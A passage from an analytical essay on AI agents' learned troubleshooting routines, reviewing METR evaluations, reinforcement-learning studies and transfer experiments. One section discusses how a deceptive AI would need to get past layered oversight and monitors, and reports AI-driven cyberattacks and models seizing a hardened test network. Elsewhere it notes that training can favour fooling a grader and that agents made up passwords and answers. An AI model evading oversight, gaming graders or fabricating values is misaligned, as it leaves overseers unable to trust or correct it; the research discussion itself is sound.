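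Chollet's objection still applies when no existing procedure fits the problem, as happened at Three Mile Island. Developers can add a procedure after such a failure, as DeepSeek did when it turned reported failures into training material, so a company and its models together can adapt even if a model alone cannot. But this takes a new round of training, and Chollet would credit the intelligence to the people who designed it. It also works only if developers can deal with new kinds of obstacle faster than they appear. That may be true of office software, but it is less likely in areas such as fraud or computer security, where opponents look for whatever a system is not prepared for.

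### What METR's "messy" tasks show

The ideal test of the premise that most obstacles suit a routine would be a survey of the obstacles in real jobs. The closest substitute comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has agents attempt the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and an automatic grader, which suit a troubleshooting routine.

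METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also examines how much these tasks differ from ordinary work, scoring the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources and novelty. They averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. Agents did much worse on the messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this result should have been the headline. However, success rates rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that messiness delayed progress in the models of that time more than it prevented it.

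METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated until at least May 2026, reports a later finding that agents' success drops substantially when METR judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. This matters for the premise because passing tests give an agent no signal that its work lacks a needed explanation or has a design that colleagues could not maintain.

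METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

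Neither of these tasks suits a routine. A weak test design does not produce an error message, nobody has published the right answer, and finding out whether a design is useful takes an expert's time. But two tasks are a small sample, and they do not show that the models lacked a concept. The models may instead have lacked taste, or knowledge of what METR's staff already had.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's data to look more directly for the features that make a task hard for agents. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 features, including whether an agent gets informative feedback, whether it can easily undo mistakes and whether known approaches are enough. The analysis then compared these ratings with how far four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, did better or worse than task length predicted. If routines explain much of agents'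 success, tasks with good feedback and reversible mistakes should be easier than their length suggests. There was almost no such pattern. Only "known approaches are enough" reached significance, and just barely, on one of three measures.

The analyst called this mostly a null result and thought the data and method were more likely at fault than the theory. The tasks were all automatically graded software tasks, with little of the variety of real work. The analyst still suspected that agents do best on tasks that resemble their training or let them improve their work step by step, and struggle when they have to come up with a new approach.

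The evidence supports the premise for well-specified software work and counts against it for work where success is a matter of judgment. The evidence does not show what share of all work is of each kind.

### Two hundred obstacles in a row

The premise that the remaining obstacles are too rare to matter may fail for long projects, which can contain hundreds of obstacles. If an agent gets past 99% of obstacles, and each failure is independent of the others and ends the project, its chance of getting through 200 obstacles is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To finish 90% of such projects, the agent could fail at only about one obstacle in 1,900.

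*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, describes an earlier version of this argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. An agent that fails 5% of the time at each step will complete a 15-step task only 46% of the time. They found this encouraging, since a modest improvement in reliability will make a large difference if models fail at long tasks only because small errors add up. In that case, there is no need to suppose that models lack anything fundamental.

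However, an agent can recover from most failures at work. If it breaks a program, it can usually restore the earlier version and try something else. The table shows how recovery changes the result if the agent's first attempt still fails on 1% of obstacles.

| What happens after a first failure | Failures that remain, per obstacle | Chance of passing 200 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure ends the project | 1% | 13% |
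| The agent recovers from half of its failures | 0.5% | 37% |
| The agent recovers from 90% of its failures | 0.1% | 82% |
| Half of the failures are silent and fatal, and the agent recovers from 90% of the others | 0.55% | 33% |

Recovery therefore greatly strengthens the argument, but only when the agent notices its failures. In the last row, perfect recovery from the failures it notices would raise the chance only from 33% to 37%, and the agent would gain far more from noticing the failures it misses.

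The assumption of independence also matters. An agent that failed at every obstacle in one project out of 100 and at none in the rest would still pass 99% of obstacles, and would finish 99% of its projects. Real failures seem to cluster. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

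Trying again is a good strategy for tasks with mixed results. It may be hopeless for those that GPT-5 always failed, but this is not certain, because METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six attempts about 53% of the time. METR doesn't report a time horizon for 99% success, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. In the 2025 results, the horizon for 80% success was already only about a fifth as long as the one for 50%.

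The time horizons are also somewhat uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that they rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts at the tasks. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for rapid improvement is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon length.

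An agent can also ask a person for help when it recognises an obstacle it cannot handle. With a 1% failure rate, this would happen an average of twice in a project with 200 obstacles, if the agent recognised every such case. If it also keeps good notes between sessions, the person might have to explain each unusual obstacle only once. A reader of the essay on crystallized intelligence pointed out that lasting memory would make weak fluid intelligence less of a handicap.

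The fourth premise is therefore plausible for supervised work where failures are visible and reversible. It is much less plausible for long unsupervised projects, and for work where one failure can do serious harm, since the calculation counts a deleted customer database the same as a wasted hour.

### Whether weakness at novelty makes AI safer

People who worry about autonomous AI have sometimes found its weakness at novel problems reassuring. The essay on crystallized intelligence called this weakness great news for safety, for as long as it lasts. An AI that wanted to deceive its developers might need very good general reasoning to get past several layers of oversight at once, such as regular testing, monitoring by specialised AI systems and security on the computers it runs on. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that an AI can hardly stage a coup if it cannot schedule a meeting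 with the other copies of itself that are involved.

Such reassurance can quickly become outdated, as happened with that 2024 essay. Its author cited models' failures at rearranging coloured blocks, especially when the wording was disguised, as evidence that they might be incapable of general reasoning. The author later added a note that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the plain and disguised versions, and that readers should now consider it more likely that models can reason generally.

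The argument about routines is also in tension with the reassurance, because if stored skills can replace fluid adaptation in ordinary work, they may also replace it in harmful work. Tyre's rough guess was an 80% chance that an AI could become strategically superhuman without much fluid intelligence, by combining specialised skills in areas such as engineering, persuasion and corporate strategy. Someone can therefore think models "not very intelligent at all" and still consider them a serious danger.

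The reassurance is strongest for actions that an AI would have to hide. Troubleshooting takes repeated attempts, and a failed attempt to deceive an overseer may leave evidence or lead to a shutdown. An AI working against its developers also cannot ask them for help when it gets stuck. These limits matter less when a human attacker directs the agent, because the attacker can supply whatever the agent lacks and choose another target if an attempt fails.

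The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks of this kind in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked increase since September. Attackers were combining cheap, capable open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed to test an organisation's defences. The agents worked faster than people without such tools, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel", and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

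Computer networks are close to ideal for troubleshooting routines. A failed login produces an immediate response, trying again takes almost no effort, and public documents describe thousands of known weaknesses. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected interface that has gone unnoticed for years. The attacks required no new ideas, so the agents' weakness at novelty did not protect the victims. It did help defenders, because they already knew how to close the gaps. The constant trials also made the attacks easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

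Evidence emerged a week later that the strongest models could do more than exploit familiar weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 per run.

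The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, and one of Windows' protections was switched off. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. It is also unclear whether the models adapted fluidly. They could try as often as they liked and saw the result each time, so a good routine and thorough knowledge of cryptography and operating systems may have been enough. But nobody had planted a route for them to find, and the NCSC responded with a new post warning that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

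## How reinforcement learning produces the routines

The argument's first premise is that training on many different tasks rewards habits that help in all of them. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this, and researchers in one experiment counted the habits before and after training. It is less clear whether training creates the habits or only makes a model use existing ones more often.

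### The policy-gradient formula

Most reinforcement learning for language models builds on a formula called the policy gradient. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, give it in roughly this form:

∇L(θ) = E[ A(c, x) · ∇ log p(x | c; θ) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and L(θ) for the average score that a model with those weights gets.
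- c is the task, and x is one attempt at it.
- p(x | c; θ) is the probability that the model makes exactly this attempt when it receives this task.
- A(c, x), the advantage, is how much better this attempt scored than other attempts at the same task.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest.
- E means the average over attempts that the model itself makes.

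The training program collects some attempts, moves the weights a small step in the direction the formula gives, and repeats. This makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Chen and colleagues had their agent try each task six times, and calculated each attempt's advantage as its score minus the average score of the other five. If two of the six pass, each pass has an advantage of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 2/5 = −0.4. If all six pass or all six fail, every advantage is zero.

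Every word the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, and the advantages for an action add up across attempts. If the agent read the documentation in both successful attempts and in one failed one, the advantages for that action add up to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, so it becomes more likely. If the agent printed a greeting in one successful attempt and two failed ones, the sum is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the greeting stays about as likely as before. Text from the environment, such as an error message, does not count as the model's output, so the model learns how to respond to error messages rather than how to write them.

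### A toy example with 100 tasks

Suppose an agent practises on 100 tasks and succeeds 20% of the time on each. Reading the error message first would raise its success rate to 50% on 60 of them and make no difference to the rest. If the agent always did this, it could expect 60 × 0.3 = 18 more successes. A trick that works on only one task can add at most one.

Training also produces far more evidence for the habit of reading error messages than for a trick that helps on only one task. If the agent tries each task eight times and reads the error message in one attempt out of ten, it will read the message in about 48 attempts at the 60 tasks where this helps. About 24 of those attempts will succeed, compared with about 10 if reading the message made no difference. A trick for one task, used equally rarely, will appear on average less than once in the eight attempts at that task. The model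 uses the same weights for all the tasks, so what it learns about error messages on one can affect how it acts on the others.

But an agent that memorised a separate trick for every task could gain up to 80 successes, compared with 18 from the habit. With a small, fixed set of tasks and enough repetition, memorisation may well produce more successes eventually. New tasks make memorisation less useful, which is one reason for developers to keep buying environments. By the same arithmetic, training also favours a way of fooling the grader that works on 60 tasks.

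### What changed in AppWorld

Chen and colleagues at Apple observed the habits forming in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. An agent operates the apps by writing short programs that call their functions. The apps have 457 functions with 1,470 parameters in total, so guessing how to call them often fails.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 72 tasks, made up of three variants of each of 24 scenarios. They scored the agent by the share of automatic checks its work passed, such as whether it had made the requested changes and no others. The agent earned no credit for reading documentation or for persisting after an error. They then compared the agent's behaviour on tasks outside the training set before and after training.

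| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up documentation, per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Giving up after a failed call (rate) | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Errors when running code, per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Submitting several blocks of code at once, per turn | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Writing "assume" or a related word, per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| Writing "dummy", per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |

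The word "dummy" usually meant that the agent was making up a value, such as a password, instead of looking it up. When the agent submitted several blocks of code at once, it was not waiting to see whether the first one worked.

In one task, the agent had to remind the user's roommates about old payment requests. Before training, it guessed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people, but after training it looked them up in the phone's contacts and reminded the right ones. In another transcript from before training, the agent left out its access token when calling the phone app, and when the call failed, it concluded that it could not use the app. Success on the ordinary test tasks rose from 39.2% before training to 71.3% after.

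This is good evidence that rewarding agents for finished work can produce troubleshooting habits that nobody asked for. It does not show how much each habit contributed, because they all changed together. AppWorld is also unusually favorable to persistent agents. Chen and colleagues note that it has no temporary failures or unsolvable tasks, so an agent that trains there never learns when to stop and tell the user.

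Surprisingly, 72 tasks were enough, even though an agent could memorise that many. The researchers think this is because the agent kept solving the same task in different ways. In 100 runs on one task, the trained agent succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those successes used a unique sequence of calls. A habit that works in many different sequences is more likely to help on other tasks than a single memorised sequence.

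Training the same model to imitate correct solutions lowered its success rate on the ordinary test tasks to 6.2%. One likely reason is that a finished solution shows which calls to make but not how to find them or what to do when one fails.

### Rewarding exploration over several tries

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so an agent gets no credit for finding out something that would help only on the next attempt. In meta-reinforcement learning, one training episode spans several attempts at the same task. The agent remembers its earlier attempts, and a later success also reinforces what it did in them.

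Suppose an agent can either start with its best guess, which works 30% of the time on every try, or spend its first try exploring, which succeeds only 10% of the time but raises its chance on the second try to 70%. If only the first try counts, guessing is better, averaging 0.3 points to exploring's 0.1. If the episode includes a second try whenever the first one fails, and a success on that try is worth 0.6 points instead of 1, guessing averages 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.43 points and exploring averages 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.48. If a second-try success were worth only 0.4 points, guessing would again be better.

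*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a variant that rewards only the last attempt, because agents rewarded on every attempt can settle for whatever earns reward quickly.

Before language agents were common, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind studied such habits in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). They trained an agent on about 700,000 games in XLand, a simulated 3D world. They still scored each try separately, but the agent learned to experiment within a try. In one test, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It kept shuffling the cubes and looking at the result until it happened on the right arrangement after about 50 seconds.

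Stooke and colleagues suggested that trial and error could be a general "fallback" for when the agent could not solve a task through understanding. This is very close to the claim that today's agents use generic troubleshooting routines in place of fluid adaptation. The fallback worked badly when one error could be final. If a task had a chasm that the agent could not climb out of, the agent fell in and stayed there, because every place in its training had a way out.

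DeepMind's next version, the Adaptive Agent, used meta-reinforcement learning. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how the researchers added hidden rules to XLand that could make two objects vanish or turn into something else when they met. During training, the agent had between one and six tries at each task and kept its memory from one try to the next. In new tasks, it first tested different combinations of objects. Once it found one that worked, it used later tries to reach the goal faster.

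On 30 new tasks that the researchers designed by hand, the agent improved over repeated tries about as quickly as human players did. But people could solve a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happened in training. The agent had learned to discover rules quickly, but mainly rules similar to those it had practised on.

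In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Their agent had up to three tries at each task. After a failed try, it wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and what to do next, and the reflection stayed in its prompt. The training also rewarded reflections that led to a better next try.

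In the game Minesweeper, the best ordinary training method produced an agent that won 52.0% of games on the first try and 55.1% within three tries. An agent trained with meta-reinforcement learning won 44.1% on the first try but 74.4% within three. In a simulated online shop, meta-reinforcement learning lowered first-try success by 5.6 points compared with ordinary training but raised success within three tries by 13.9 points. The agent trained this way had learned to give up some immediate success for information, as in the toy calculation.

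The agent did better still when its prompt contained only the reflections on what went wrong, without the full record of earlier tries. It then won 80.5% of Minesweeper games within three tries.

Training took about twice as long because the agent had to finish one try before starting the next. A more serious limitation for real work is that every try began from the same position. An agent that has sent a wrong email or deleted a file usually cannot return to where it started.

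### Whether training creates habits or makes them more frequent

Even before training, the agent in AppWorld looked up documentation three times per attempt. This suggests that reinforcement learning may only make a model use its existing habits more often. The formula gives this view some support, since it averages over the model's own attempts and so cannot directly reinforce an action the model never takes.

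In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that reinforcement learning does not expand the range of problems a model can solve. They compared models trained this way with the base models they started from, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Over one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

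Training can make a model better on average but less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a model uses method A in 95% of its attempts and method B in 5%, and most training problems need A. Training might reduce the use of B to 0.01%. The model would then solve more problems on the first attempt. But for a problem that needs B, the chance of trying B at least once in 100 attempts would fall from 99% to 1%.

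A base model with hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 only rarely, but it produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The researchers also found that base models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' answers, but they tested this on only two competition problems.

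#### Evidence that training can add solutions

Yue and colleagues' models answered without using tools, and the researchers suggested that interaction with an environment might change the result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. Some of their questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained agent solved five that the base model did not, and failed on one that the base model solved. The base model was slightly better on the first attempt, so the pattern was the reverse of the one Yue and colleagues found.

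The difference is small, however. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. There were three gains and three losses even on 100 mathematics problems that the search training did not cover. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that the training mostly shifted the agent towards strategies it already had, especially better ways of using what it found. They think this can make new problems solvable, but only if the base model already uses a suitable strategy occasionally.

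A stronger counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which tested Qwen3-4B on a family of artificial puzzles. The base model solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After several stages of reinforcement learning, the model solved all the test puzzles. This is hard to describe as making existing solutions more frequent, and it shows that training can teach a new skill. But the model practised on 742 puzzles from the same family, so the result doesn't show that it can work out an unfamiliar kind of puzzle by itself.

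Both effects may occur in one training run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter mathematics model, far larger than the others in this dispute. They report an early "discovery" phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve grew, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. A study of only the second phase could easily miss the first. Outside researchers cannot compare the strongest closed models of late 2026 with their base versions, because the developers do not release those versions.

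#### When practice narrows exploration

Interaction with an environment does not always prevent the narrowing. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on three puzzle games, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing ice without falling into a hole) and Sudoku. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each cell shows the success rate on a single attempt, followed by pass@8, the rate of success on at least one of eight attempts.

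| Game | Before training | After ordinary training | After learning to predict the game first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3% / 47.3% | 25.6% / 34.0% | 59.8% / 69.5% |
| FrozenLake | 17.2% / 49.2% | 22.1% / 30.7% | 70.9% / 75.0% |
| Sudoku | 1.6% / 11.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 59.6% / 94.9% |

In Sokoban and FrozenLake, ordinary training made the model somewhat more successful on single attempts but reduced its pass@8. In Sudoku, the model lost the little success it had. However, pass@8 in Sokoban rose for two of the four models. Both measures also rose in a simulated shop and a text-based household, where situations are described in ordinary language.

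Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' poor grasp of the games. The model receives a Sokoban board as rows of symbols, which look very unlike its earlier training text. Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore added a description of where things were, and had the model play and learn to predict what each move would do. The last column of the table shows how much this helped.

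These agents could try, fail and try again thousands of times, yet practice alone did not give them a usable model of the game. They did much better once researchers had arranged for them to learn one. The agents were very small models by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger one might not need the help, but the experiment shows that trial and error can narrow an agent's behaviour before it has understood its situation.

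### Obstacles that the base model never solved

The base model may already have been able to solve some of the five questions that Zhai and colleagues' training appeared to add, since a model that fails a question 64 times may still solve it on a later attempt.

If Yue and colleagues are right, an obstacle beyond the base model's abilities will remain so after reinforcement learning. Developers would need a better base model, or they could train the existing one on a stronger model's written reasoning, which expanded the range of problems it could solve in Yue and colleagues' tests. Learned routines could still help, because an agent that has learned to open the manual can bring in knowledge its base model lacked, as long as someone has written it down.

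The replies to Yue and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that training can make habits frequent enough to combine into solutions the base model would practically never produce. Suppose a repair takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the repair in one attempt out of 100,000. If training on simpler tasks raises each step's success rate to 60%, without teaching any new steps, the agent will complete the repair in about 8% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 64.

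Reinforcement learning can build a routine only if the agent already takes each step occasionally and simpler tasks reward that step. If a routine has five steps and one requires an idea the agent never has, improving the other four achieves nothing. Developers can add easier training stages that lead up to the missing idea, but only once they know about the obstacle. Until then, an agent that encounters the obstacle during real work has to find the idea itself or look it up.

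## Whether trained routines carry over to new environments

The agent in AppWorld kept its new habits on tasks it had not practised, but those tasks used the same simulated apps. The argument's second premise also requires the habits to persist and remain useful in a new environment. Small models trained in a single environment improve little in others and sometimes get worse. Larger models trained on varied office work have gained several points on benchmarks outside their training, including some in software engineering.

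### One environment at a time

Xi and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in five environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop. SearchQA is a set of questions that the agent answers with the help of a search engine. TextCraft is a text version of crafting items in the game Minecraft, ALFWorld is a household described in text, and BabyAI is a grid where the agent walks to objects and picks them up. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five. These are the scores for the 7B model, out of 100:

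| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment usually improved scores in others, but only slightly. The 7B model gained an average of about 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Of the 40 held-out scores for the two models, 28 rose and 12 fell.

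Training on SearchQA produced the largest gain, raising the 7B model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example, the untrained agent typed the shopper's entire request into the search bar and chose an item from the wrong category, while the trained agent searched for the key details and found the right product. Skills transferred here as the second premise predicts, although both environments depend on writing good search queries. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with training in the shop raising the SearchQA score by only two points.

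Transfer to ALFWorld was much harder, and search training lowered the 7B model's score there from 26.6 to 16.8. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so the agent learns that something went wrong, but not whether it misnamed an object, stood in the wrong place or forgot to open a cupboard. If there were five equally likely causes, an agent trying one fix at a time would need three tries on average, compared with one if the message identified the cause. Four such mistakes would then use 12 of the 20 turns that Xi and colleagues allowed per test, instead of four.

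### Why BabyAI training hurt shopping

After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, the worst result in the table. BabyAI shows the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent comes to depend on this list and struggles in environments that do not provide one. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their results for the 3B model, whose shopping score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training with the same list.

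Two Stanford students tested the explanation in a course project. They trained one copy of the 3B model with the list and another with only some general examples of how to write an action. Both copies raised the success rate in BabyAI from 27% to 32%. When the students removed the list, both copies succeeded 27 to 28% of the time, compared with 19% for the untrained model. In ALFWorld, both copies solved only one game in 80, the same as the untrained model, and adding a similar list didn't help.

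One of the recorded games suggests a different cause. The agent had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. It went to the fridge, found no apple, and picked up a potato instead. By turn 26 it was repeatedly trying to put the potato in the microwave and to cool it with a "refrigerator", which the game calls a "fridge". Each attempt returned "Nothing happens". Heading straight for a suitable object in view is usually right in BabyAI, but in this ALFWorld game the agent needed to keep looking for the apple.

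This experiment weakens the explanation but doesn't fully account for the 7B model's decline. The students trained only the 3B model and did not test it in the shop. A model that solves one game in 80 also has almost no room to get worse. The students' training raised the BabyAI score by about 5 points, compared with 25 in Xi and colleagues' experiment, so it may not have been enough to produce the same dependence.

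### Searching again without changing the search

Xi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the agents' failures into eight kinds. One was "confirmation bias", in which an agent becomes sure it has the right answer and stops checking. It made up more than 10% of failures in every setting, so training did not make the agents check their answers reliably, even in the environments where they had trained. In SearchQA, guessing or making up an answer accounted for 23.8% of failures by agents trained there and 21.2% by agents trained elsewhere.

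Other mistakes were much more common in unfamiliar environments. In the shop, agents trained there contradicted themselves or forgot what they had already found in 4.3% of their failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. Agents trained elsewhere also failed far more often overall, so the gap across all attempts was even larger.

A routine can carry over to a new environment without helping there, as two agents' attempts at the same SearchQA question show. Both agents failed at first. The agent trained on SearchQA then made its queries more specific and recovered. The agent trained in ALFWorld kept retrying with nearly identical searches, got the same results and failed. A useful retry habit includes knowing what to change, which may depend on the environment even if the general advice to try again does not.

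### When training lowers every other score

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports worse results. Researchers at Meta and three universities trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The model could do almost nothing in SciWorld, so they first trained it to imitate expert solutions there, along with some of its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained four copies with reinforcement learning, each in a different environment. Every copy improved in its own environment, by 20 to 61 points. All twelve scores in the other environments fell, by an average of about 4 points from a starting average of 23%.

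The models' earlier training may explain part of the difference from Xi and colleagues' results. Xi and colleagues began with models that had not practised in any of the five environments. The Meta team's model had already practised in three of its four, so further training could make it forget what it had learned. Imitation training partly prevented this. When the team trained an earlier version of the model in Sokoban, its success in the shop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. After imitation training, the same Sokoban training lowered it only from 38.3% to 34.0%.

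That protection did not extend to Sokoban, which the imitation training had left out. After training in the shop or the household, the earlier version became slightly better at Sokoban, while the later one became worse. Forgetting doesn't explain every loss. More practice in the shop cut the earlier version's success in the household from 25.8% to 10.8%, even though it had no earlier household training to forget.

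#### Rich observations and long plans

The Meta team also looked for features of the training environments that limited the damage. SciWorld training did the least harm by their ranking, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Two properties roughly matched this order:

- **State information richness** is how much the agent has to take in at each step. The team measured it by the average length of an observation, which was 3,114 characters in Sokoban, 3,063 in WebShop, 2,851 in SciWorld and 1,572 in ALFWorld.
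- **Planning complexity** is how hard it is to put together a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The team measured it by the average length of an attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps. It was 44.0 steps in Sokoban, 43.5 in SciWorld, 42.0 in ALFWorld and 33.9 in WebShop.

The realism of the training environment mattered less. An agent trained on Sokoban's abstract box puzzles succeeded in 13.0% of SciWorld tasks, while one trained in the more lifelike household environment succeeded in 10.0%. Both rates were below the starting rate of 18.0%.

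Four environments are too few to establish that these properties matter, and the gap in planning complexity between SciWorld and ALFWorld is tiny. The team therefore changed one property directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the agent's observations in half of the training attempts. The agent had to learn to pick out the relevant information, while the goal, the possible actions and the reward stayed the same.

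When training started from the earlier version of the model, adding distractors to the observations raised the shop-trained agent's success in the household from 10.8% to 17.8%, and the Sokoban-trained agent's success in the shop from 15.0% to 24.8%. This is better evidence than the ranking, because only the observations had changed. But the distractors mostly reduced the losses. Of the 15 off-domain scores the team reports for agents trained with distractors, 14 were still below the scores before training.

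Written reasoning made an even larger difference in some cases. An agent trained on household tasks to act without first writing out its reasoning succeeded in 77% of them, compared with 73% for an agent that did write it out. In the shop, the first agent's success rate was only 0.8%, compared with 15.2% for the second. An agent that learns to go straight from observation to action can do very well in one environment but has little to apply when the observations change. However, shop-trained agents did better at Sokoban without written reasoning.

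### Reading practice on a virtual computer

Cheng and colleagues, whose agent worked around a broken chemistry package, found wider benefits when they trained models on the same kind of virtual computer. The training tasks were ordinary reading questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and academic material. The researchers stored the texts as files, sometimes among unrelated ones, instead of putting them in the prompt. The agent had to find the right file, read it and save an answer, and the reward depended only on that answer.

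They then tested the agents on other subjects, with the same computer and tools. The table shows two open models' percentage scores before and after training.

| Subject | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 → 53.3 | 41.5 → 42.7 |
| Physics | 25.6 → 30.3 | 28.9 → 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 → 63.3 | 54.0 → 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 → 13.2 | 18.2 → 17.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 → 17.6 | 23.9 → 36.1 |
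| Following instructions | 29.0 → 38.7 | 40.3 → 38.0 |
| Software repair | 11.2 → 12.8 | 45.0 → 48.0 |

The small model improved in every subject, even though its training on news articles would not have taught it subjects such as chemistry. Some of this gain was recovery from earlier mistakes. Before training, the model scored lower in mathematics with a computer than the 46.0% it scored without one. It also worked without clear direction, taking almost 24 turns per task. After training it took seven, and it used a larger share of them to run calculations, handle files or fetch outside resources. The larger model, which already used the computer competently, gained a lot on long documents, but its other scores changed by only a few points, and two fell.

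Some of what the small model learned also helped it without the computer. When it answered directly, its mathematics score rose from 46.0% to 51.0% after training, and its answers contained more phrases such as "let's verify". A habit of checking had apparently carried over from working with files to written reasoning.

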